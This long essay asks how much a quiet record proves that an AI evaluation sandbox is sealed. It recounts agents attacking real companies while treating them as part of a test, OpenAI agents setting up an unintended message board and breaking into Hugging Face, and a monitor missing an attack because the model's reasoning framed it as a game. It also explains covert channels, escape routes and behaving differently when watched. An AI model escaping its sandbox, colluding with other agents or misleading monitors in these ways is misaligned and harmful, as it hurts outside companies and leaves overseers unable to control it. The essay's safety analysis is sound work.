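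The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then broke into the systems of an unrelated company. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

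Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, but then wrongly decided that it was not. It gave two reasons. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. The computers' clocks also showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When security companies' automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

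In July, Anthropic took this reasoning more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It withdrew part of that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Meanwhile, Anthropic had shown the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged a sign that a system was real after only about 1 in every 100 actions.

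Researchers also replayed the run from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped trying to publish the package by the original route only when they inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. In 22% of the replays with that line, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

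The same method made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. For Opus 4.7, added signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

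It is unclear whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. Either way, its written reasoning describes a real attack as a move in a game, and someone searching the transcripts who believes the sandbox is sealed has no obvious reason to disagree.

Anthropic found that an AI monitor could make this mistake. It gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of the monitors it uses to review records after a run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, too few to have triggered an alert, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident. It would also have caught the research model, though probably only because that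 model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it.

A model may also keep quiet deliberately. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. A model with this awareness could leave the sandbox boundary alone while it thinks it is being watched. Anthropic measured a related effect in the Mythos 5 replays, where the model normally admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but did so in 27% when researchers told it that its operators would not read the answer.

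### Signs that OpenAI saw

People at OpenAI noticed some of what was happening at the time. OpenAI has since traced the agents' first unexpected use of the software service to 20 April. In late May, when agents first reached the internet through the service, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of prohibited internet access, but the evaluations continued.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was probing machines across the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a stepping stone to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. The tool had worked and people had understood much of the record, but they did not treat it as a sign that the boundary was failing.

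A breakdown led to the repairs. The agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated the outage and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. On 5 and 6 July they took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Yet the staff who answered the June alert had known about the board for more than a week. Recognising the record is therefore not enough unless the knowledge reaches someone who can stop the evaluation.

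Agents regained internet access on 8 July through a flaw that the repairs had not addressed. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a security incident without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own infrastructure. The agent actions that triggered it were not part of the Hugging Face break-in, and at first nobody saw a connection. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation.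 By then, 12 days had passed since the agents regained internet access.

There were signs of a leak from May onwards, so this was not strictly a case of silence. But anyone who knew only that OpenAI had repaired a faulty service and resumed its tests would have had no reason to suspect a leak. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Almost everything known about those missed signals comes from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing a period that OpenAI had chosen, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's own investigation. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their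 data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Their report is good evidence about what the agents they investigated did in the days around the break-in, but it cannot confirm what OpenAI's staff saw in May or how they reached their decision in June.

### One fault at several companies

According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular's customers OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, announced that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests. This OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's own environment.

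Irregular says its customers' later disclosures all refer to the same issue that one of them first disclosed on 30 July. It traces the issue to one evaluation scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to get into a company database. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that they believed matched no real company, but it matched a real, little-known web domain. Internet access was on, and in a handful of runs, different models attacked the real site. Irregular says it fixed the problem before the first disclosure.

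The statement about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its three incidents in July involved a different fictional scenario. Both accounts may be right if the "issue" is the open internet access and the shared company name is only its best-known consequence. Irregular does say that most of the problems it found came from the controls on internet access.

A shared fault also weakens the combined evidence from several quiet records. Suppose that, in June, three developers had compared notes on Irregular's environments and each had reported no sign of a crossing. Their reports would not have been independent confirmations that the environments were sealed, because the developers relied on the same supplier and, quite possibly, on the same untested assumption about internet access. An error in that assumption could have left all three records without any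 sign of a crossing.

Such an environment can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. Irregular points out that people keep registering new domains, so a company name that is fictional when the evaluator chooses it may belong to somebody a year later. If the sandbox has had internet access all along, a model looking for the fictional company may find nothing in the first year and a real business in the second.

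The number of such cases in Irregular's environments is not public. Security experts told The Record that Irregular's statement leaves key questions unanswered. The Record also notes that the statement added no new information to the earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how many of Irregular's quiet runs were quiet because nothing had crossed the sandbox boundary.

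## How much a quiet record is worth

Silence can make it more probable that a sandbox is sealed, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives how much the evaluator's 1,000 quiet runs change that probability.

Let π be the prior, the probability the evaluator gives to an open route before she has made any runs. Let s be the probability that the record stays quiet if a route is open. If the sandbox is sealed, the record is certain to be quiet, assuming that she investigates and dismisses any false alarms. The posterior, which is the probability of an open route after a quiet record, is then

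P(open | silence) = πs / (πs + 1 − π)

The numerator is the probability that a route is open and the record is quiet anyway. The denominator adds the probability that the sandbox is sealed. If an open route would never show up in the record, s is 1 and the posterior equals π, so she has learned nothing. For any prior between 0 and 1, the posterior is lower than π exactly when s is less than 1, which means that an open route would sometimes have shown up. The more often it would have, the more strongly silence favours "sealed".

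A blog post at Econlib quotes a shorter proof by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The prior probability of a leak is a weighted average of its probability after an alarm and its probability after silence, so if an alarm would raise the probability, silence must lower it. An evaluator who would treat an alarm as evidence of a leak must therefore treat silence as evidence against one, though that evidence may be very weak.

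The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in a 2009 paper using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly. For a quiet record, the ratio is 1/s in favour of "sealed". Sober's main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one is evidence that the species have a common ancestor, so failing to find one is evidence that they do not. This second kind of evidence is very weak, because few organisms leave fossils and an intermediate could easily have existed without anyone finding its remains.

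Sober also discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's story about a fishing net. If the net's holes let small fish through, the catch will consist of large fish whatever lives in the lake, so the catch is not evidence that the lake has no small fish. Similarly, if an evaluator's instruments could not register a crossing, a quiet record would not be evidence that no crossing had occurred.

### Trials that were too small

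In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against misreading trials that find no statistically significant difference between two treatments. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They often call a trial without a significant difference "negative", as if it had shown that the treatments were equally good, but usually the trial was just too small. In a sample of 71 such trials from a leading journal, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

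One trial compared the drug octreotide with injections to close bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they used 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points. According to Altman and Bland, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed enough to matter.

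The slogan holds almost exactly here. The chance of a non-significant result would have been 95% if the treatments did not differ, because of how researchers define significance, and also 95% if there were a worthwhile difference. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the lack of significance was not evidence for either conclusion.

Weak results can still add up to useful evidence. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors drew the wrong conclusion for years because they read each non-significant trial as a failure instead of combining the results. A single quiet run is likewise almost worthless as evidence, so the evaluator has to work out how much evidence a thousand of them provide together.

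### One run and a thousand

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose the evaluator starts with a prior of 20% that some unpermitted route is open. If one is, the chance that an agent tries it in a given run is 0.05. An attempt works with probability 0.2, an instrument records a successful crossing with probability 0.5, and a person recognises the record for what it is with probability 0.5. The detection probability, d, is the product of these four links:

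d = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

So an open route would show up in one run out of 400, on average, and would go undetected in any given run with probability 0.9975. She puts that probability into Bayes' theorem as s and finds that one quiet run lowers the probability of an open route from 20% to 19.96%.

If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in the next, the probability that all n of them stay quiet despite an open route is

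s = (1 − d)ⁿ

An unsealed sandbox would stay silent through 1,000 runs with probability 0.9975^1000, or about 0.082. Silence is therefore about 12 times as likely if the sandbox is sealed, and the posterior probability that it is unsealed falls to about 2.0%. An evaluator who accepts these figures has learned a lot from the silence.

The result depends heavily on d, though, and small errors in the links multiply. If agents tried the route in 0.5% of runs instead of 5%, an identical record of 1,000 quiet runs would lower the probability of a leak only to 16.3%.

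A quiet record can also include crossings that nobody recognised. With the original figures, an agent gets out through an open route in 1% of runs, and a person recognises only a quarter of these crossings. If the evaluator's sandbox does leak, 1,000 quiet runs will contain seven or eight unrecognised crossings on average.

### What the runs have in common

The 2.0% figure assumes that the runs are independent, but the evaluator's are not, because they all used the same configuration, model and monitoring system. If her log search misses one crossing because it went through an approved service, as happened at OpenAI, it will miss every other crossing that does the same. Or the model may have learned in training never to touch a certain kind of boundary, in which case all 1,000 runs leave that kind of boundary untested.

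A simple way to include this in the calculation is to give an undetectable share, u, to routes that these runs and monitors would never reveal. With probability u, an open route is of this kind and the record stays quiet however long she goes on. With probability 1 − u, the route can be revealed, and each run has the chance d of doing so. The probability of silence despite an open route becomes

s = u + (1 − u)(1 − d)ⁿ

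and the posterior, as before, is πs / (πs + 1 − π).

If the undetectable share is 30%, another invented figure, then s after 1,000 quiet runs is about 0.357 instead of 0.082. The probability of an open route is then about 8.2%, four times as high as under independence.

| Quiet runs | Probability of an open route if u = 0 | Probability of an open route if u = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
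| 1 | 19.96% | 19.97% |
| 100 | 16.3% | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 7.0% |

The right-hand column stops falling at about 7.0% because her runs can never reveal some routes. Among 100 sandboxes that match her beliefs, 80 are sealed, 14 have a route that her runs can reveal, and 6 have a route that they cannot. After 1,000 runs in each, all 80 sealed sandboxes are still quiet, as are all 6 with an undetectable route and, by luck, an average of about 1.1 of the other 14. Of these 87.1 quiet sandboxes, 7.1 leak (8.2%). More runs would eventually expose the 1.1 but never the 6, leaving 86 quiet sandboxes, 6 of which leak (about 7.0%).

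In general, as n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks to nothing and s approaches u. The floor is therefore

πu / (πu + 1 − π)

and the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/u. With an undetectable share of 30%, an endless quiet record is worth a factor of 3.3 at most. To get a factor of 100 from silence, the evaluator would need good reason to believe that no more than 1% of the possible leaks are of a kind she would never see, and more runs of the same sort cannot give her that reason.

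How she should spend her effort therefore depends on how many runs she has already done. Early on, more runs help a lot. After the first thousand, further runs can lower the probability by only about 1.2 percentage points. Halving the undetectable share, for instance by adding a monitor that covers approved services, would lower it to 5.2% with no further runs, provided that she also checks the existing runs with the new monitor and finds nothing. Reading the same logs twice as carefully would raise the detection probability but leave the floor unchanged.

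Real routes do not divide neatly into two kinds. Some may show up once in a million runs, so the probability would keep falling below 7.0% as quiet runs accumulate. But such a route is effectively undetectable in any test the evaluator could realistically run. It has a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed for 1,000 runs, and she would need about 700,000 quiet runs to halve the odds that it exists.

The choice of prior matters too. With the same 1,000 runs and the same undetectable share, someone who started at 5% would end at about 1.8%, and someone who started at 50% would end at about 26%. Both use the same likelihood ratio, 2.8, so the difference in their conclusions comes from their priors. An evaluator who publishes only her posterior hides how much of it comes from her prior. If she publishes the likelihood ratio and the assumptions behind it, readers can apply it to their own priors.

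### The rule of three

Many evaluators would rather not state a prior. They can use a shortcut that doctors often use when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no events in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the event has probability p in each trial. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They advised using it for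 more than 30 patients.

The evaluator recognised no crossings in 1,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3% per run. If the true rate were higher than that, she would have had less than a 5% chance of recognising none. This bound is a better finding to publish than "no crossings". Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, gave the same advice to medical researchers who had dismissed treatments even though their data did not rule out a sizeable benefit.

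But this bound applies to the rate of recognised crossings under the conditions of those runs, and the actual rate may be higher. If people recognise only a quarter of crossings, as in the invented example, the bound on the actual rate is 1.2%, and if they recognise none, there is no bound.

The rule also does not give the probability that a route exists. In the example, an open route that can be revealed produces a recognised crossing in 0.25% of runs. This is below her 0.3% bound, so the evaluator could report the bound correctly even if her sandbox had the leak she was worried about.

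A more capable model would change the escape rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability figure holds only for the environment where it was measured. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to apply test results from one environment to a different one. For a sandbox, the model inside is a large part of the environment. Suppose the next model always tries to get out and always succeeds if there is a way. Its chance of escaping is then the probability that a route exists, which the evaluator put at 8.2%. Her bound of 0.3%, which comes from the same 1,000 runs, does not apply to this model.

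### Cautious assumptions that reassure

The shortcut does not really avoid the question of the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors gave a new one to 167 patients, and none reacted. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's.

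Hardly anybody would have thought a twelvefold risk likely beforehand, so Winkler and colleagues tried a prior centred on the old agent's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, the upper 95% bound was 0.11%. They also tried several priors that statisticians use to represent having no information. These usually lead to similar answers when an event has occurred at least a few times. With zero events, the upper bound ranged from practically nothing to 1.8%, depending on which of these priors they used.

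Some of these priors are even less suitable for a sandbox. A uniform prior treats every crossing rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. It puts half its weight on rates above 50%, though nobody believes the rate is that high, and no weight on a rate of exactly zero. An evaluator using it could never conclude that crossings were impossible, however long the silence. The calculation with a 20% prior avoids this because it starts with an 80% probability that the sandbox is sealed.

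Winkler and colleagues also object to choosing pessimistic figures for the sake of caution. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The doctors needed the test's false-positive rate to work out how likely she was to be ill. The rule of three gives a deliberately high figure for that rate, which made the illness look less likely. Using that figure, Casey's chance of having the disorder was only about 2%, but with their best estimate, based on everything they knew about the test, it was 5.3%.

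The same thing can happen with a sandbox. Suppose the evaluator assumes the worst about her agents and has them trying any open route in half of all runs instead of 5%. The detection probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.025. Her runs would then almost certainly have revealed any route they could reveal, so the probability of a leak drops from 8.2% to the floor of 7.0%. If she had also left out the undetectable share, it would drop to practically zero. Assuming that the agents are more dangerous has made the sandbox look safer. When she is judging the sandbox, an assumption is cautious only if it makes the sandbox look less safe, so she should assume that agents seldom try.

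### How vets show that a country is free from disease

Vets regularly have to defend the claim that a whole country is free from something, such as a particular infection in its cattle. They cannot test every animal every day, and trading partners want more than an assurance that nobody has reported a case. *Demonstrating Pest Freedom*, which applies the vets' method to plant pests, says that partners are becoming less willing to accept claims whose basis they cannot see.

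Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, showed how to put a number on such a claim. For each part of a surveillance system, they build a scenario tree, a diagram of the steps that lead from infection to detection. In routine surveillance, an infected animal has to develop visible signs, the farmer has to notice and report them, and somebody has to test the animal. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the sensitivity of that part, the chance that it would detect the disease if the disease were present. Combining the parts gives the sensitivity of the whole system, S. If the system has found nothing, then

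P(free | nothing found) = (1 − π) / (1 − πS)

where π is the prior probability that the country is infected. This is the evaluator's formula in different letters. Her s is the chance that a leaking sandbox stays quiet, so S is 1 − s, and one minus the probability of freedom is her probability of an open route. In these terms, her 1,000 runs are a surveillance system with a sensitivity of 64%, which could never exceed 70%.

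A review by Meletis and colleagues (2024) describes scenario trees as widely used in countries that claim freedom from infection. The method works for cattle because vets know much more about their tests than the evaluator knows about hers. A laboratory can run a blood test on animals known to be infected and count how many it misses. The evaluator's figures for the four links were not based on such data, though she could measure some of them by deliberately making harmless crossings.

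Cattle also do not hide. A vet can draw a sample from a register of farms, and an infected cow does not behave differently because of a survey. Wild animals are harder to survey because nobody has a list of them, and a successful control programme leaves so few that vets struggle to catch any. An agent in a sandbox may hide on purpose if it recognises a test, so testing can lower the chance of detection.

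The two claims also differ in meaning. Vets try to show only that infection is below a chosen level, called the design prevalence, which the survey must be able to detect. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling to substantiate freedom*, a study of two cattle diseases, uses a design prevalence of 0.002, or two herds in every thousand, taken from an international animal health code. With a perfect test and a random sample from a large population, the rule of three gives a required sample of 3 divided by 0.002, or 1,500 herds. If all of them test negative, the vets can be 95% confident that fewer than two herds in a thousand are infected, but a country with 40,000 herds could still have a few dozen infected ones.

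This is acceptable partly because infections spread, so a disease that one survey misses will probably have reached more herds by the next. Routes out of a sandbox do not multiply in this way, and "sealed" means that there are none, so the evaluator has no design prevalence to use.

She can, however, update her estimate over time as the vets do. *Application of techniques for the quantitative analysis of complex surveillance systems* (Cameron and Martin, 2011) describes how repeated surveillance builds up a cumulative probability of freedom. The vets adjust each year's posterior for the risk that the disease has since been introduced, then use the result as the next year's prior. The evaluator should do the same when her sandbox changes. If a colleague's update to the settings has a 2% chance of opening a new route, her 8.2% rises to about 10%, even though the record is still quiet.

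### Very low rates

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this problem long before AI agents ran in sandboxes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so an engineer who treated it as a black box and waited for a failure would need more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems cost so much that a test can rarely use more than ten copies.

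Evaluators are better off in one respect, because they can start thousands of runs at once and the rule of three depends on the number of runs, not the hours. Butler and Finelli allow for this kind of exception. If a system receives only one input a month in use and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the same test takes about 16 days. They considered this exception irrelevant to aircraft, whose control systems process ten or more inputs a second.

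Being able to make many runs helps evaluators less than it seems to, because they also make far more runs in ordinary use. Suppose a developer plans 10 million runs a year and wants to be 95% confident that the rate of recognised crossings is below one a year. By the rule of three, it first needs 30 million runs without a recognised crossing. At its planned rate of use, that would take three years, during which it would have to rely on the sandbox without having shown that the rate is that low.

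A forecast from a quiet record becomes unreliable quickly for the same reason. Take someone who has no idea what the rate of recognised crossings is and so begins with a uniform prior. After n quiet runs, the probability that the next m are also quiet is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 quiet runs, this person can be about 95% sure that the next 50 will all be quiet, but only about 50% sure that the next 1,000 will be. A more realistic prior gives a better forecast, but the improvement comes from the prior and not from the runs.

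Fixing faults as they are found does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. They explain that some faults cause failures more often than others. Testers find the frequent ones first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

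The routes out of a sandbox probably follow the same pattern. Agents find the easy ones first, monitors catch the noisy ones, and evaluators close both. This makes a leak less likely, but the remaining routes are the least likely to be tried or noticed. In the example with 100 sandboxes, 14 had a detectable route and 6 an undetectable one. If repairs closed half of the detectable routes and none of the others, the undetectable share of open routes would rise from 30% to 46%, and silence from the repaired sandboxes would be worth a factor of at most 2.2, down from 3.3.

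A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume perfect repairs, and that for a safety-critical system there is no limit to the harm a bad repair might do. In their view, the only way to become confident that a repair added no new fault is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. An evaluator who closes a leak therefore cannot simply add her next quiet run to the thousand she already has.

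## Why the list of escape routes is never known to be complete

Instead of counting quiet runs, the evaluator can work on the boundary itself by listing every route out of the sandbox and closing each one. If r₁ to rₙ are the unpermitted routes on her list, her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

∀r (r = r₁ ∨ r = r₂ ∨ … ∨ r = rₙ)

¬Open(r₁) ∧ ¬Open(r₂) ∧ … ∧ ¬Open(rₙ)

therefore ∀r ¬Open(r)

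The argument is that every possible route is on the list and every route on the list is closed, so no route is open. Philosophers call this eliminative reasoning, and detectives use it when they rule out suspects one by one. The argument is valid, and it is more practical than relying on quiet runs because it replaces a claim about all routes with n separate checks that she can finish.

Saying that the list is complete means saying that no route is missing from it, which is a negative claim of the same form as "no route is open". Checking the listed routes does not help to establish it. Suppose an evaluator has correctly closed all 20 routes on her list but thinks there is a 10% chance that an open route is missing from it. Her probability that the sandbox is sealed is then 90%, and more work on those 20 routes cannot raise it.

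Someone listing a sandbox's escape routes could guarantee a complete list by adding "anything else" as the last item, but she could not check that "anything else" is closed. An item has to be specific before anyone can check it, and a list of specific items can leave something out.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson set out an early list of this kind in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he calls the service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He observed that a service that leaks data will generally leave no sign, whereas one that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence.

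Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels use anything the service can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file. Some storage is easy to overlook. If the operating system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can signal to its owner by opening and closing a file, without writing to it. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the customer's use of the service. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy and light work, and a program elsewhere on the machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson points out that, with a suitable code, any effect greater than zero can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly.

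A rule of "total isolation", which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, would block all of these at once. Lampson rejected it as impractical, because even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and somebody has to find and block every channel through it. Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that any rigorous method could identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of his argument, he treated his own examples as a sufficient list because they covered the full range of possibilities he had been able to think of.

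Closing a channel can be as hard as finding it. To close the channel that depends on system load, Lampson proposed that the customer specify the load in advance and the operating system enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply to Lampson that identifying every stored object is difficult but possible, and that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead. He concluded that closing covert channels would slow the system down unreasonably.

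### A table of shared resources

Ten years after Lampson's note, people still found such channels mostly by ad hoc methods. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a systematic search that starts from the system's resources instead of ideas for attacks. Information can pass from one program to another only if the first can change something that the second can observe. The analyst therefore draws a table with a row for every attribute of every shared resource and a column for every operation the system offers, such as opening or locking a file. Attributes get separate rows because one program may be able to see only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The analyst marks whether each operation can change or observe each attribute, discards the rows that don't contain both kinds of mark, and examines the rest.

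This simplified table describes an invented case and has a column for each side of the boundary instead of one for each operation. A sandboxed program shares a machine with a reporting program outside the sandbox, and the evaluator has permitted one route, a results file.

| Attribute | Program inside | Program outside | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the results file | Can change | Can observe | Permitted route |
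| Contents of the settings file | Can observe | Can observe | No route, because neither can change it |
| Contents of the scratch folder | Can change and observe | No access | No route |
| Free space on the disk | Can change and observe | Can change and observe | Possible route in both directions |
| Time on the clock | Can observe | Can observe | No route, because neither can change it |

An evaluator who checked only read permissions on files would miss the route in the fourth row. The outside program cannot open the scratch folder, but the folder takes up space on a disk that both programs use, so the outside program can detect when the disk fills up. The evaluator can close this route by giving the sandbox a fixed share of the disk. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes the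 same remedy for shared memory.

The marks only identify candidates. For each one, the analyst has to work out whether two programs could use it to communicate, a step that Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight. Many candidates are harmless, for instance because the two programs are allowed to communicate anyway or because the change reveals nothing useful. In his example, a small file system with eight operations, five attributes had both kinds of mark, and two of those were potential channels.

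The method also finds indirect routes. If logging in reads the password file and then updates a record of active users, anyone who reads that record may learn something about the passwords. The analyst therefore marks the operation that reads the record as also observing the password file, and repeats this step throughout the table until there are no new marks to add. This finds chains of any length, provided that every link has a row in the table.

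The invented table has no row for the processor. If both programs share it, heavy work inside the sandbox slows the outside program, which can measure the delay with the clock. The evaluator could check all five rows perfectly and still miss this channel, because the method covers only the resources in her model of the system.

In his own example, Kemmerer built the table first from a plain English description and then from a formal specification, which states exactly what each operation does. The second table had a row that the first lacked, for the answer a program gets when it asks whether a file is locked or open. He expected the finished code to add more rows. For instance, a real system can record only a limited number of programs as users of a file, and programs may be able to signal to each other by using up those places. Kemmerer therefore recommended updating the table at every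 stage of development, and claimed only that the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel.

According to Gligor, user manuals treat the system as a black box. Formal specifications go deeper but still leave out a significant amount of real code, including code for debugging, auditing and monitoring performance. Such code may contain channels, even though people assume it has nothing to do with security. A monitor that the evaluator installs to watch for leaks could therefore add one itself. An analyst who reads the source code can potentially find every storage channel except those in the hardware, but Gligor calls this very labour-intensive.

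Automated tools help with the labour but raise many false alarms. According to Gligor, one tool reported 117 forbidden flows of information in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms. In a real secure system made by Honeywell, analysts had to examine 68 suspicious flows to find 14 that caused covert channels.

The table is still in use. A May lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) includes it among the methods for detecting covert channels, alongside noninterference, the property that nothing an outside observer sees depends on what happens inside. The lecture advises eliminating each channel if possible and otherwise reducing the rate at which it can carry information.

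If the evaluator takes that second option and slows a route down without closing it, her second premise is false, and she can claim only a limit on how much the listed routes can carry. The channels that Kemmerer's method revealed in the design of a real network device could typically carry 20 bits per second, and at worst 5,000, though he expected much lower rates in practice because other programs would interfere. At 20 bits per second, a 24-hour run could send out about 216 kilobytes, as much text as a short book.

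Covert channels may matter less for an AI evaluation than they did for Lampson's customer. Kemmerer notes that a covert channel needs a sender and a receiver who cooperate. The owner of Lampson's service is waiting for the data, but an AI agent usually has nobody outside watching the processor for a signal. The most likely exception is another agent, since agents at OpenAI set up a message board that their developer had not intended. An agent can also do damage through an ordinary network connection without a partner. An evaluator with limited time can reasonably start with the routes that need no partner, as long as she does not then describe the sandbox as sealed.

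### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford describes a similar difficulty in science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they have thought of. Stanford argues that it often was not. He argues that scientists, including those studying heredity in the nineteenth century, repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their time equally well and that later scientists came to accept. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and it seems to apply directly to an evaluator who has closed every route she can think of.

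*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) collects cases in which people learned that a system needed a certain property only after somebody had exploited its absence. One case is seL4, the core of an operating system. Few systems have been examined as carefully. It has only 8,700 lines of code, and researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof about it, including a proof that it keeps information confidential. Some years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof had missed this route because it did not cover timing.

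Designers of AI evaluations have had similar surprises. SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 tasks in which a model has to escape from a container through a weakness the designers put there. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that models found four unintended shortcuts during the benchmark's development. AISI, which helped to build the benchmark, comments in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* that container setups can easily end up with gaps even when security-conscious teams design them.

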